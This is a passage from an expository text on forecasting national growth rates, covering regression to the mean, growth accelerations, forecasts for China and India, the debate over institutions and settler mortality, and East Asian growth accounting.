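of the variation. Even an economist who measured every permanent trait perfectly could expect to explain only 60 per cent of the differences in growth over 30 years. Levine and Renelt's basic regressions already explained between 46 and 62 per cent with imperfect measures. Some regressions can exceed the limit because they include events from the same period, such as coups. With persistence of 0.25 the limit falls to 0.5.

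Even this model overstates how predictable growth is. If the permanent part never changed, growth rates in distant decades would be as closely correlated as those in adjacent decades. The correlations in the table instead fall towards zero as the gap between decades widens, so a country's growth advantage seems to fade over time.

Easterly and colleagues proposed a second model that fits this better. Each country approaches an income level its own traits can support, as in Sala-i-Martin's estimates of convergence, and its growth slows as it gets closer. Worldwide technical progress determines long-run growth. Once most countries are close to their levels, persistence turns slightly negative, because a country that has a lucky decade tends to grow more slowly afterwards. They found negative persistence among American states between the 1970s and 1980s, and among provinces in China and Colombia.

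In the first model, decades of bad luck leave a country permanently poorer than it would have been, while in the second its income eventually returns to the level it would have reached without them. But both models imply that an unusually high growth rate will probably fall.

### A rule for forecasting

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low growth to be followed by growth nearer the average. A forecaster can allow for it with a simple rule:

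forecast = average + persistence × (past growth − average)

If average growth is 2 per cent a year and persistence is 0.25, the forecast for a country that has grown by 7 per cent a year is 2 + 0.25 × 5, or 3.25 per cent. For a country that has shrunk by 1 per cent a year, it is 2 − 0.25 × 3, or 1.25 per cent.

The rule improves on extending a trend, but mostly because extending a trend is such a bad method. Suppose growth over a decade has a standard deviation of 2 points across countries, and the forecaster somehow knows the next decade's average. With persistence of 0.25, the typical errors are:

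| Forecast for the next decade | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| The country's own past growth | 2.45 |
| The average, for every country | 2.00 |
| The average plus a quarter of the gap | 1.94 |

Forecasts that ignore a country's past growth are more accurate than forecasts that extend it. Forecasts that give past growth its proper weight are only slightly better than those that ignore it. Extending past growth is better than ignoring it only if persistence is above 0.5.

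In the first model, a longer record of past growth deserves more weight. With persistence of 0.25, the weight is 0.25 for one decade of growth, 0.4 for the average of two decades and 0.5 for the average of three. But Pritchett and Summers found that 20-year records predicted later growth better than 10-year records only in the 1980s, and that more recently they predicted it worse.

A lender using the rule in 1961 would have correctly favoured Taiwan over Pakistan, but with very little confidence. Taiwan's output had grown by 6.9 per cent a year in the 1950s and Pakistan's by 3.3 per cent. The rule shrinks that lead from 3.6 percentage points to 0.9. Between 1961 and 1976, Taiwan's income per head grew six percentage points a year faster than Pakistan's.

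### Growth accelerations

If growth rates change so often, a forecaster would like to know when they are about to rise. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched for such turning points between 1957 and 1992. They counted an acceleration when income per head met three conditions:

- it grew by at least 3.5 per cent a year over eight years;
- this was at least 2 points faster than in the preceding period of the same length;
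- it ended above its earlier peak, which rules out countries that were only recovering from a slump.

They found 83 accelerations, including South Korea's in 1962, Indonesia's in 1967 and China's in 1978. Growth typically rose by 4 percentage points or more. Africa had the most accelerations, 20, because it had the most countries, but its rate per country was the lowest of any region. A country had about a 25 per cent chance of starting an acceleration in any decade. At that rate, around three of the 12 Asian economies in Rosenstein-Rodan's scoring table would have started one within ten years.

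Saying which three would have been much harder. Hausmann and colleagues checked whether accelerations followed the events that economists expected to cause them, allowing up to five years for an effect:

| Possible trigger | Accelerations that followed it | Triggers followed by an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Economic liberalisation | 14.5% | 18.8% |
| Change of political regime | about half | 13.9% |
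| Large improvement in the terms of trade | just over a quarter | about 5% |

The team also combined the triggers in a statistical model. Even for the accelerations that did happen, the predicted odds were about 9 to 1 against. Moves towards autocracy raised the chance of an acceleration more than moves towards democracy did. Knowing this would not have helped forecasters much in the early 1960s, when armies took power in both South Korea and Burma but only South Korea's growth accelerated.

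The list of accelerations depends partly on the definition and the data. Requiring fast growth for five years instead of eight raises the count to 125, and requiring ten lowers it to 37. The team could check 53 of the original episodes against World Bank data, and found about three quarters of them again. Xu (2011) repeated the study in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?* and argued that its results were fragile to changes in the sample and measures. If so, the triggers are an even weaker basis for a forecast.

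Economists also disagreed about investment, which was central to the 1960s forecasters' calculations. Hausmann and colleagues found that the investment share rose by about 16 per cent around the start of a growth acceleration. Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, dated the turning points differently and found that investment played a negligible role in takeoffs, which were associated mainly with growing international trade.

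It was also hard to know whether an acceleration would last. Of the 69 the team could follow for another decade, growth stayed above 2 per cent a year in 37, slowed to between 0 and 2 per cent in 16, and turned negative in 16. Accelerations that began with an external shock tended to fade, while economic reform made a lasting acceleration more likely.

### Forecasts for China and India

By 2013 China's income per head had grown by more than 6 per cent a year for over three decades, and many forecasters expected rapid growth to continue. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast growth per head of 6.6 per cent a year for China and 6.7 per cent for India from 2011 to 2030. The World Bank and a Chinese government research centre projected that China's output per worker would grow by 8.3 per cent a year up to 2015, slowing to 6.2 per cent by 2021–25. Fogel, who had correctly expected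 East Asia's rapid growth to continue, predicted in 2010 that China's economy would reach 123 trillion dollars by 2040.

Pritchett and Summers called this enthusiasm "Asiaphoria". They thought forecasters were repeating an old mistake, and cited Paul Samuelson, who wrote in his 1961 textbook that the Soviet economy had a substantial chance of overtaking America's by the 1980s.

Their own method was a version of the forecasting rule. They estimated how growth in one decade had depended on initial income and growth in the previous decade, then applied the estimates to China and India. The resulting forecasts for China were growth per head of 5.0 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3 per cent in the following decade. For India they were 4.2 and 3.9 per cent. A separate equation for the full 20 years gave 3.9 per cent for China and 3.0 per cent for India.

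Compounding makes these differences large. If both countries kept growing as fast as they did in 2000–10, their combined output in 2033 would be about 42 trillion dollars higher than under the average of the slower estimates.

When Pritchett and Summers varied their method, they found that booms had persisted more than slumps. The persistence coefficient averaged 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for those growing more slowly. Even the higher figure implied growth of only about 5 per cent for China and 3.8 per cent for India over the next decade. They also tested whether large countries grow more steadily, and found that growth was slightly less persistent in those countries.

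### Why the slowdown might be sudden

The average growth rates in these forecasts could obscure an abrupt change. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1967 to 1980, and then did not grow for 22 years. Pritchett and Summers listed 28 episodes since 1950 in which income per head grew by more than 6 per cent a year for at least eight years. The median episode lasted nine years. By 2010, 21 of the episodes had ended, 19 of them in slower growth. Median growth after an episode was 2.1 per cent a year, close to the world average.

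These are some of the episodes:

| Economy | Years | Growth per head (% a year) | Growth in the next episode (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| South Korea | 1982–91 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Singapore | 1968–80 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Malaysia | 1970–79 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Thailand | 1987–95 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Ecuador | 1970–78 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Jordan | 1974–82 | 8.2 | −4.4 |

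Pritchett and Summers found that rapid growth was a much stronger warning sign of a sharp slowdown than income was. Some economists had expected China to slow because of a "middle-income trap", in which countries stall once they are no longer poor. For a country at China's income, Pritchett and Summers estimated a 4.5 per cent chance of a sharp slowdown if it was growing at the average rate and a 14.4 per cent chance if it was growing as fast as China. Raising income to 20,000 dollars added only about one percentage point.

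They also had a political explanation. In their view, investors in China relied more on relationships with officials than on courts and laws. These relationships can support very fast growth, but a shift in political power may cause many investors to lose confidence at once. As evidence, they cited 22 large moves towards democracy that followed above-average growth. Growth slowed in all but one case, by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

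Much of that slowdown would probably have happened without any political change. The countries had been growing by 4.8 per cent a year on average, and with persistence of 0.25 the forecasting rule predicts a fall to 2.7 per cent, which accounts for 2.1 of the 3.5 percentage points.

The table of fast episodes has a similar weakness. It shows what happened once fast growth had ended, as a participant named Williams pointed out in the conference discussion of the paper, which the San Francisco Fed published. A forecaster needs to know what usually happens over the next ten years to a country that is still growing fast, including the cases in which the boom continues. The regressions estimate this, and they predict a milder slowdown.

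### The catch-up argument

Justin Yifu Lin, then chief economist of the World Bank, had argued in *China and the Global Economy*, a 2011 address, that China could keep growing fast. Rich countries must invent new technology, which is slow and costly, while poorer ones can adopt what already exists, so a country far behind has more room to grow. Lin estimated that China's income per head in 2008 was 21 per cent of America's, roughly where Japan had been in 1951, Taiwan in 1975 and South Korea in 1977. Over the next 20 years, those three economies grew by 9.2, 8.3 and 7.6 per cent a year, so he thought China could grow by 8 per cent a year for another 20 years.

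Others made related objections to Pritchett and Summers. In the 2017 conference paper *Perisperity versus Asiaphoria*, Liu argued that persistence measures how stable the differences between countries are, which has little to do with whether one latecomer can keep growing fast. Paul Hubbard wrote in the East Asia Forum that statistical rules miss changes such as China's market reforms, and in the 1970s would have failed to predict its boom. The Lowy Institute's *Why Larry Summers might be wrong about China's growth* proposed using the income level of rich countries as the benchmark instead of the world's average growth rate.

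Pritchett rejected the idea that poor countries naturally catch up with rich ones, because for most of the twentieth century they had not. Since the mid-1990s, however, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. His own regressions with Summers reflected the change, and in the latest ones China's low income added 1.5 percentage points to its predicted growth and India's added 2.0.

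A more serious problem with Lin's comparison is that he chose countries that had succeeded. In his commentary on the paper, the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh noted that Brazil grew about as fast as South Korea and Taiwan between 1960 and 1980 and then stalled. A fair comparison would include every country that had once been as far behind the United States as China was. Hsieh agreed that distance from the richest countries mattered and thought China and India could therefore have decades of fast growth ahead. But no country of their size had ever grown so much, and he wrote that "we simply do not know" whether their growth would continue.

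The comparison also depends on uncertain income estimates. In *The logic of China's rise* (2025), Lin put China's income per head in 2019 at 22.6 per cent of America's, and compared that level with Japan's in 1956 and South Korea's in 1985. This is barely higher than his figure for 2008, although China had grown much faster than the United States in between. The two estimates cannot both be right, and the choice between them changes how much catching up China appears to have left.

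By 2025 Lin thought China had the potential to grow by 8 per cent a year until 2035, but expected it to grow by 5 to 6 per cent. Like Kamarck's remarks about Africa's potential, the higher figure is hard to test, so only the lower one is useful as a forecast.

### How the forecasts have done

Growth in both countries has so far been closer to Pritchett and Summers's ten-year estimates than to a continuation of the earlier boom:

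| Growth per head (% a year) | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2000–10 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| OECD forecast, 2011–30 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2013–23 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Official statistics, 2013–23 (approximate) | 5.6 | 4.8 |

Their estimates were about 0.6 percentage points too low for each country. The gap would have been wider without the pandemic, which nobody had included. Some economists think China's official statistics overstate its growth. If they do, the estimate for China was more accurate than it looks.

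Lin's 2011 figure of 8 per cent was for total output. His later averages imply that China's output grew by roughly 6.7 per cent a year from 2010 to 2024, so he was too optimistic by more than a percentage point.

The sudden stop has not happened. China's growth per head fell by about 4 percentage points between 2000–10 and 2013–23, almost as much as it did at the end of the median episode of fast growth, but the fall was gradual. In 2024 and 2025 China's output still grew by about 5 per cent a year, and India's by roughly 7 per cent. To match the 20-year estimate of 3.9 per cent, China's growth per head would have to average only about 1.5 per cent from 2026 to 2033. If it stays near 5 per cent, the estimate will be too low, but by less than its standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

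Predicting that China's growth would slow has been easier than predicting when. In Equitable Growth's *In Which I Once Again Bet on a Substantial Growth Slowdown*, the economist Brad DeLong admitted he had been wrong four times in a row, then bet on a slowdown again.

### Why some countries stay fast

Even if growth persists only weakly across all countries, a few can grow fast for decades. Suppose growth averages 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points in each decade, and persistence is one third. Averages over three decades then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If these averages follow a bell curve, about three countries out of 142 would average more than 5 per cent a year for 30 years, through a mix of good traits and luck.

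Growth above 6 per cent is harder to explain this way. The same calculation gives about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one such country, but Taiwan, South Korea and China each sustained that pace for roughly 30 years. Pritchett and Summers chose the start and end dates to fit each boom, which makes long runs easier to find. Even so, three cases suggest that more than ordinary variation was involved.

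The model in which a country's traits determine its income level could explain why growth stayed high in the East Asian economies and Botswana. Easterly and colleagues thought these countries might have adopted policies that could support incomes far above what they had. Their growth would then stay high until they had closed much of the gap, even if high growth rarely lasted in countries already near the income levels their traits could support.

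Suppose two countries each have output per worker at 15 per cent of the American level, about where South Korea and Taiwan were in 1960. One has policies that could eventually support 75 per cent of the American level, which South Korea and Taiwan had reached by 2010, while the other's policies could support only 20 per cent. If American output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year and each country annually closes 1.8 per cent of the gap (measured in logarithms) between its current level and the level its policies could support, the first starts out growing by 4.9 per cent a year, still slower than South Korea and Taiwan actually grew, and the second by 2.5 per cent. A forecaster who knows only how far the two countries are behind the United States would predict the same growth for both.

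## Institutions as the missing variable

Many economists think a country's institutions largely determine how high an income it can eventually support. Institutions are the rules that shape economic and political behaviour, such as property rights and limits on rulers, and the enforcement of those rules. In 2012 the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson applied this idea to the 1961 forecasts. In a blog post that the development economist Chris Blattman quotes, they wrote that Rosenstein-Rodan went wrong mainly because "he completely ignored the role of institutions and politics".

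Economists have fairly good, though disputed, evidence that institutions affect how rich a country becomes. But a forecaster who had rated Asia's political institutions around 1960 would probably have put India and Ceylon ahead of Taiwan.

### How institutions could affect growth

A farmer who expects officials to seize the harvest has little reason to buy a pump. Secure property rights encourage people to invest because they can expect to keep the proceeds. Limits on rulers make those rights believable, since people have little reason to trust a ruler's promise to respect property if no court or parliament can restrain him. It also matters whether new firms can enter a market, because they often bring better methods. Existing firms may ask their political friends to keep these competitors out.

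In his lecture slides *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu (2011) calls institutions "inclusive" if they protect property and let most people take part in the economy, and "extractive" if they let a small elite take much of what others produce. Extractive institutions tend to last because the elite can use its wealth to stay in power.

Acemoglu and Robinson allow that a country with extractive institutions can grow for a while. According to The Economist's 2012 review of their book *Why Nations Fail*, they explain China's boom by the government's ability to move people from subsistence farming into industry, but say the growth will eventually stop without political reform. This exception makes the theory harder to test. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama complained that most societies mix inclusive and extractive institutions, so one can always attribute growth to the inclusive ones and stagnation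 to the extractive ones after the fact.

### Settler deaths as evidence

Rich countries usually protect property well, but this does not show that secure property made them rich. They may be able to afford better courts, and people who rate institutions may give rich countries higher scores because they are rich. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson looked for something that had changed institutions without otherwise affecting income today. They chose the death rates Europeans had faced in different colonies.

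"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" argues that disease affected which institutions Europeans set up in their colonies, and that those institutions still affect incomes today. Where Europeans could survive, as in Australia, many settled and demanded the legal rights they had at home. Where disease killed them, as in the Congo, a few officials ran a state designed to extract wealth. After independence, local elites often took over the same system. Europeans knew the risks. In 1785 a British committee rejected a plan to send convicts to an island in the Gambia River because too many would die, and the government sent them to Australia instead.

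The team collected death rates for soldiers, sailors and bishops, mostly from the 19th century, and applied them to 64 former colonies. The rates ranged from 8.55 a year per 1,000 men in Australia to 2,940 in Mali. (A rate can exceed 1,000 because the calculation replaces each man who dies.) For institutions, they used a risk-rating firm's index of how safe foreign investors were from expropriation between 1985 and 1995, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then estimated

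effect of institutions on income = effect of death rates on income ÷ effect of death rates on institutions

A death rate about 2.7 times as high, which is an increase of one in its logarithm, went with an index 0.61 points lower and a logarithm of income about 0.573 lower. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rise of 0.94 in the logarithm of income for each extra point on the index, which makes a country about 2.6 times as rich in the long run.

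Chile scored 2.24 points higher than Nigeria, which on this estimate would make it about eight times as rich. It was actually 12 to 13 times as rich. The estimate has a standard error of 0.16, so the predicted ratio could reasonably be from 4 to 17. The estimated effect also fell to 0.69 when the team allowed for malaria and to 0.58 when they left out Africa.

### The dispute over the death rates

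Albouy (2012), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, pointed out that only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders. The original team had given each of the other 36 a rate from somewhere they considered similar. Angola and Uganda, for instance, got a rate from a French campaign in Mali.

The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had worse food and water and died of disease much more often. Indonesia's rate was about ten times Malaysia's because the troops in Indonesia were at war. The team used campaign rates more often for countries that are poor today, which exaggerated the link between deaths and institutions.

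When Albouy dropped the 36 borrowed rates and controlled for campaigns and forced labourers, the effect of death rates on institutions shrank from −0.61 to −0.35 and was no longer statistically significant. The main estimate is calculated by dividing by this effect, so if the true effect could be zero, the estimate could be almost anything. Albouy's corrected confidence intervals for it are often infinite.

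In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) objected that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of the sample. They also thought the line between campaigns and ordinary service was too blurred to code. But they agreed that the highest death rates were unreliable, so they capped them at 250 per 1,000, which a leading authority of the time had given as the maximum for the unhealthiest places. With the cap, their result held even for Albouy's 28 countries. Albouy considered the cap arbitrary because it removes much of the variation within Africa.

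A cap seems reasonable, since a rate of 400 would have deterred settlers about as much as one of 2,000. Still, the result depends on how one treats the extreme values in 28 countries, which makes it weaker evidence than the original estimate suggested.

The records behind these death rates existed long before 1961, so a forecaster could in principle have used them. The sample includes seven of the 12 Asian economies in Rosenstein-Rodan's scoring table, counting Pakistan and Bangladesh as one. Among these seven, lower death rates went with faster growth from 1961 to 1976, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But Hong Kong's rate of 14.9 came from a British force campaigning 1,200 miles away, near Beijing. Soldiers in Hong Kong died at a rate of 285 between 1842 and 1845, and using that figure lowers the correlation to about 0.1. The other five economies, including South Korea and Taiwan,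 are not in the sample.

Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, suggested that the settlers may have brought their own education and skills more than their form of government. They found that settler deaths were more closely correlated with schooling than with institutions. If so, the 0.94 partly measures the effect of schooling.

In October 2024 Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics for their work on institutions and prosperity, which revived the argument over that work. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reported economists' complaints about the data and the weak link between deaths and institutions. It added that such flaws leave the data consistent with other theories but do not make the theory wrong. The Japan Times (2024) praised the three for asking why some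 countries succeed when most economists preferred smaller questions, but conceded that many of their answers can be criticized.

Green (2024), in *Are we allowed to be unimpressed by Nobel prize winners?*, repeated a 2012 objection that Acemoglu and Robinson had struggled to explain China's sustained rise. They expected Chinese growth to stop. It has not stopped yet, but their prediction is hard to judge because it had no date.

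### North and South Korea

The division of Korea is closer to an experiment, and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2004) use it as one in *Institutions as the Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*. Until 1945 the two halves shared a government, a language and a long history. The North then adopted central planning and state ownership, while the South kept private property and markets. By 1980 income per head was $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North, and the gap later grew far wider. The two halves had differed little in geography and culture, so politics must explain most of the gap.

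Glaeser and colleagues accept this but draw a different lesson. They use the Polity database, in which political scientists rate the limits on each country's ruler from 1 (almost none) to 7. Between 1950 and 1980, North Korea averaged 1.71 and South Korea 2.16. Neither country restrained its rulers much, so Glaeser and colleagues attribute the South's growth to its dictators' decision to respect property. South Korea became a democracy only in the 1980s, when it was already much richer than the North.

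The two sides disagree partly over what "institution" means. Acemoglu and colleagues count secure property as an institution no matter who guarantees it, while Glaeser and colleagues reserve the term for lasting constraints. The distinction matters to forecasters because they can look up a constitution but can only guess at a dictator's future choices.

It was also not obvious at the time which half of Korea would do better. The North had inherited most of the heavy industry. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson, who knew well how the two systems differed, visited the North in 1964 and wrote admiringly of a "Korean miracle" there.

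### The 2012 reading of the 1961 forecasts

Acemoglu and Robinson printed part of Rosenstein-Rodan's table on their blog and concluded that he had got it almost completely wrong. In a passage reprinted in *The "Big Push" and Institutions* (2012), they described theories like his as purely economic, with growth depending on how much a country saved and received in aid.

He did not check property rights or limits on rulers, but he based his growth forecasts partly on how well he thought each country ran its administration. Considering the quality of government did not stop him from overrating India and Burma.

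*Why predictions fail*, a reply on the development blog Aid Thoughts, raised the more general problem that a failed forecast does not show which missing factor made it fail. Rosenstein-Rodan also left out geography, natural resources, export prices and health, so one could blame any of them. The blogger compared Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning to saying that a car with no wheels will not move because it has no tyres.

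The blogger also suspected Acemoglu and Robinson of showing only the worst rows of the table. The full set of Asian projections supports them on this point, since the projected ranking of the 12 economies had a correlation of −0.57 with the outcome.

Their examples only partly fit the theory. They noted that Haiti and Argentina had done worse than Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Panama. Haiti's score on the 2001 paper's expropriation index is very low, at 3.73, but Argentina's, at 6.39, is higher than those of the Dominican Republic (6.18) and Panama (5.91). They also contrasted India with the fast-growing economies of East Asia, but India's score of 8.27 was slightly higher than Hong Kong's.

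Blattman largely sided with them, but he admitted that economists lacked "much hard proof" about which institutions matter and why. The 2001 paper has the same gap, since it treats institutions as a "black box" and doesn't identify which concrete reforms would make property more secure. A forecaster who wanted to include institutions in 1961 would first have had to decide what to rate.

### Would ratings from 1960 have picked the winners?

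The easiest thing to rate would have been whether voters had chosen the government. This was the position in January 1961, when Rosenstein-Rodan dated his paper:

| Economy | Government in January 1961 | Growth per head, 1961–76 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Elected in 1960; the army took over in May 1961 | 7.8 |
| Taiwan | One party, under martial law | 7.5 |
| Singapore | Elected, under British sovereignty | 7.1 |
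| Hong Kong | British colonial | 6.1 |
| Thailand | Military | 4.4 |
| Malaya | Elected | 4.1 |
| Ceylon | Elected | 3.2 |
| Indonesia | Authoritarian, under President Sukarno | 2.7 |
| Philippines | Elected | 2.4 |
| Pakistan | Military | 1.5 |
| Burma | Elected; the army took over in March 1962 | 1.3 |
| India | Elected | 1.1 |

The seven economies with elected governments went on to grow by an average of 3.9 per cent a year, and the other five by 4.4 per cent. By June 1961 a coup had moved South Korea into the second group, which changes the averages to 3.2 and 5.0 per cent. A forecaster who favoured elected governments would have done worse than one who ignored politics, and much worse if the forecast had been made after the coup. India has the top score of 7 for limits on its rulers in the Polity ratings, but it grew more slowly than any other economy in the table.

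None of this shows that dictatorship is good for growth. The unelected governments include Pakistan's and Indonesia's, and 12 neighbouring economies are too few to settle the matter.

Elections may also be the wrong measure, since the theory is mainly about secure property. But the expropriation ratings in the 2001 paper start only in the 1980s, and they mostly reflect how governments had recently behaved. In 1984 both Singapore and the Soviet Union were rated among the ten countries with the lowest risk. Iran's score rose from 1 to 9 between 1982 and 1997, although nobody had placed significant new limits on its rulers. A similar rating of South Korea in January 1961 would have reflected the behavior of a government that fell four months later.

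The 2001 paper mentions South Korea in the 1960s as a country that gained from improving its institutions. On that account, the improvement came after Rosenstein-Rodan's forecast, so he would have had to predict it.

The results are similar across a larger set of countries. For each decade from 1960 to 2000, Glaeser and colleagues tested whether income, schooling and limits on rulers at the start of the decade predicted growth during it. Schooling was a strong predictor, but limits on rulers predicted growth only in the 1980s. Average institutional ratings over a whole period do correlate with growth in that period, but this may be because ratings improve as countries get richer. When the researchers used the previous decade's average instead, the correlation disappeared.

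Institutions are hard to use in forecasting partly because most poor countries had similar political systems. Between 1960 and 2000, the least educated countries spent 66 per cent of the time under autocrats who lasted at least five years. A ranking by political system would put nearly all of these countries at the bottom, so it would not help predict which of them would grow.

In *Reply to Acemoglu and Robinson’s Response to my Book Review*, the economist Jeffrey Sachs (2012) criticised Acemoglu and Robinson's theory mainly for predicting growth poorly. He argued that political institutions in 1960 explain little of the growth from 1960 to 2010, and that someone who held the theory in 1980 could not have used it to forecast the next 30 years. In their earlier response, Acemoglu and Robinson had written that they would "much rather leave the predictive game to Sachs".

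Sachs explained the East Asian cases by separating invention from imitation. Inventing new technology may require an open political system, but a poor country can grow by adopting what others have invented, and an authoritarian government can organise that quite well. It may have good reason to try if it faces a hostile neighbour, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

His own predictors have some of the same weaknesses, though. He preferred variables such as schooling, a temperate climate and distance from the coast, which economists selected after seeing the growth. The Philippines also had good schools, and Singapore is almost on the equator. He attributes Singapore's success partly to its position on the main shipping route between Europe and East Asia, but Ceylon's capital, Colombo, was on the same route.

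A broader definition of institutions predicts growth better. The Adelman-Morris index ranked Taiwan and South Korea above the other Asian economies it covered. It combined political conditions with literacy and other social indicators, so limits on rulers contributed little to its success.

### Slow institutions and fast changes in growth

Because growth persists only weakly from one decade to the next, institutions that stay the same for decades cannot explain much of why a country grows faster in some decades than in others. This is a problem for a theory that traces institutions back to colonial times. *Create inclusive institutions and call me in a century!* (2012), a post on an economics blog, made this point and concluded that the theory was of little use over periods of 5 to 25 years. The post added that countries' institutions became more alike between 1960 and 2000 while their incomes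 diverged.

Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that they are explaining income levels, which are stable. A forecaster can still turn their estimate into a growth rate by using Sala-i-Martin's finding that a country closes about 1.8 per cent of the gap to its own long-run income level each year. A one-point increase on the expropriation index raises the logarithm of long-run income by 0.94, so growth initially rises by 0.94 × 1.8, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. The gain fades as the country approaches its new long-run level.

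South Korea's growth beat Rosenstein-Rodan's projection by 6.4 percentage points a year. For better institutions to explain that whole gap, the country's institutions index would have had to rise by nearly four points almost at once, far more than the 2.24-point difference between Nigeria and Chile. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate studies, but unless countries can catch up much faster than 1.8 per cent a year, better institutions account for only part of the boom.

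The alternative is that institutions change quickly. Polity's rating of the limits on Haiti's rulers was 1 until 1989, 6 in 1990 and 1 again from 1991. It then reached 7 before falling to 3 in 2000. Freedom House classed 29 per cent of the world's countries as free in 1973 and 40 per cent in 1991. If changes like these drive growth, institutions can explain why it swings from decade to decade, but forecasting growth then requires forecasting coups and elections.

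Forecasting growth may sometimes even require forecasting who will be in charge. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after an ordinary change of leader is weak evidence of the leader's effect. In 2005 Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths should have nothing to do with growth.

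They found that growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain. The effect was strong in autocracies, but they could not detect one in democracies. A one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, enough to make a country 25 per cent richer after 15 years. However, growth could rise or fall after a death, and the test does not identify good leaders in advance.

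This fits another of Glaeser and colleagues' findings, that growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies. In June 1961, a forecaster could reasonably have given South Korea, under its new military government, a much wider forecast interval than India without knowing whether South Korea's growth would be near the top or the bottom of that interval.

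## Accumulated knowledge as an explanation and a forecasting tool

Some economists think South Korea and Taiwan outgrew their neighbours because their people had accumulated practical knowledge, such as how to build ships or run a steel mill. People may need years to learn these skills, whereas a government can change its laws in a week. The statistics of 1960 hardly covered such knowledge. They recorded how many children attended school and how much firms spent on machines, but not what the children learned or what the firms could make.

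### Learning on the job

Lucas (1993) began *Making a Miracle* by comparing South Korea and the Philippines, which he thought had looked much alike in 1960. He put income per head at about 640 dollars in both, in 1975 prices. In both countries, nearly all children of primary age and about a quarter of those of secondary age were in school. The Philippines seemed slightly ahead, with 13 per cent of people in their early twenties at college against 5 per cent in South Korea, and with industry producing a larger share of output. But from 1960 to 1988 income per head grew by 6.2 per cent a year in South Korea and 1.8 per cent in the Philippines.

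Lucas looked for an explanation in learning by doing, in which workers get faster at a task as they repeat it. In American shipyards during the Second World War, the hours of work needed to build a ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent each time a yard's total output to date doubled.

This kind of learning slows down if a factory keeps making the same thing. Suppose each doubling of total output cuts the hours of work per unit by 20 per cent, and a factory makes the same number of radios every year. Its total output doubles between the first year and the second, so output per hour rises by 25 per cent. After ten years, another year's production adds only a tenth to the total, and output per hour rises by about 3 per cent. After 30 years, the gain is about 1 per cent a year.

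In Lucas's model, a country avoids this slowdown by continually moving workers to goods it has not made before, as long as some of what they learned on the old goods carries over. It also has to trade. Koreans and Filipinos had similar incomes in 1960 and so wanted to buy similar things. If Korean workers moved into new products faster than Korean shoppers did, they had to sell those products abroad. Lucas concluded that rapid growth through learning requires a large volume of trade, in a passage from his later lectures reprinted in the blog post *Unconditional Convergence and a Theory of Economic Miracles* (2007).

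The same passage also shows a gap in the theory. Lucas asks readers to imagine that South Korea "somehow shifts its workforce" into new goods while the Philippines does not. The model explains the effects of the shift but not why it happened in only one of the two countries. A forecaster who fully accepted the theory in 1961 would have known that a poor country could grow at 6 per cent a year, but would still have had to guess which country would do so.

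The two countries were also less alike than Lucas suggested. The Philippines was about a third richer than South Korea by the purchasing-power figures used to score the 1961 projections. Pyo and Ha (2005), in *Technology and Long-run Economic Growth in Korea*, object that South Korea had carried out a land reform in 1950 and the Philippines had not. In 1975 the richest tenth of households received 28 per cent of income in South Korea and 39 per cent in the Philippines.

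### Growth from more labour and more capital

The World Bank gave a similar account of the region in its 1993 book *The East Asian Miracle*. Birdsall (2025), one of the book's eight authors, recalls in *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* that they credited the fast-growing economies with very high productivity growth and attributed it to what firms learned by exporting.

Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, measured that productivity growth and found little of it. He used the usual growth accounting method, subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth, but measured labour more carefully than most. He weighted each kind of worker by earnings, so an educated or experienced worker counted as more labour than an unskilled one.

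From 1966 to 1990, Singapore's output grew by 8.5 per cent a year, its capital by 11.5 per cent and its labour by 5.7 per cent. Owners of capital received 53 per cent of the country's income and workers 47 per cent. The growth of productivity was therefore

8.5 − (0.53 × 11.5) − (0.47 × 5.7) = 8.5 − 6.1 − 2.7 = −0.3 per cent a year

By this estimate, Singapore had become rich without producing any more from a given amount of labour and capital than it had in 1966. Young's results for the four economies are below. Those for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming, and for Taiwan he corrected for an unusual method of measuring government output.

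| Economy | Output growth (% a year) | Capital growth | Labour growth | Labour's share of income | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 0.47 | −0.3 |

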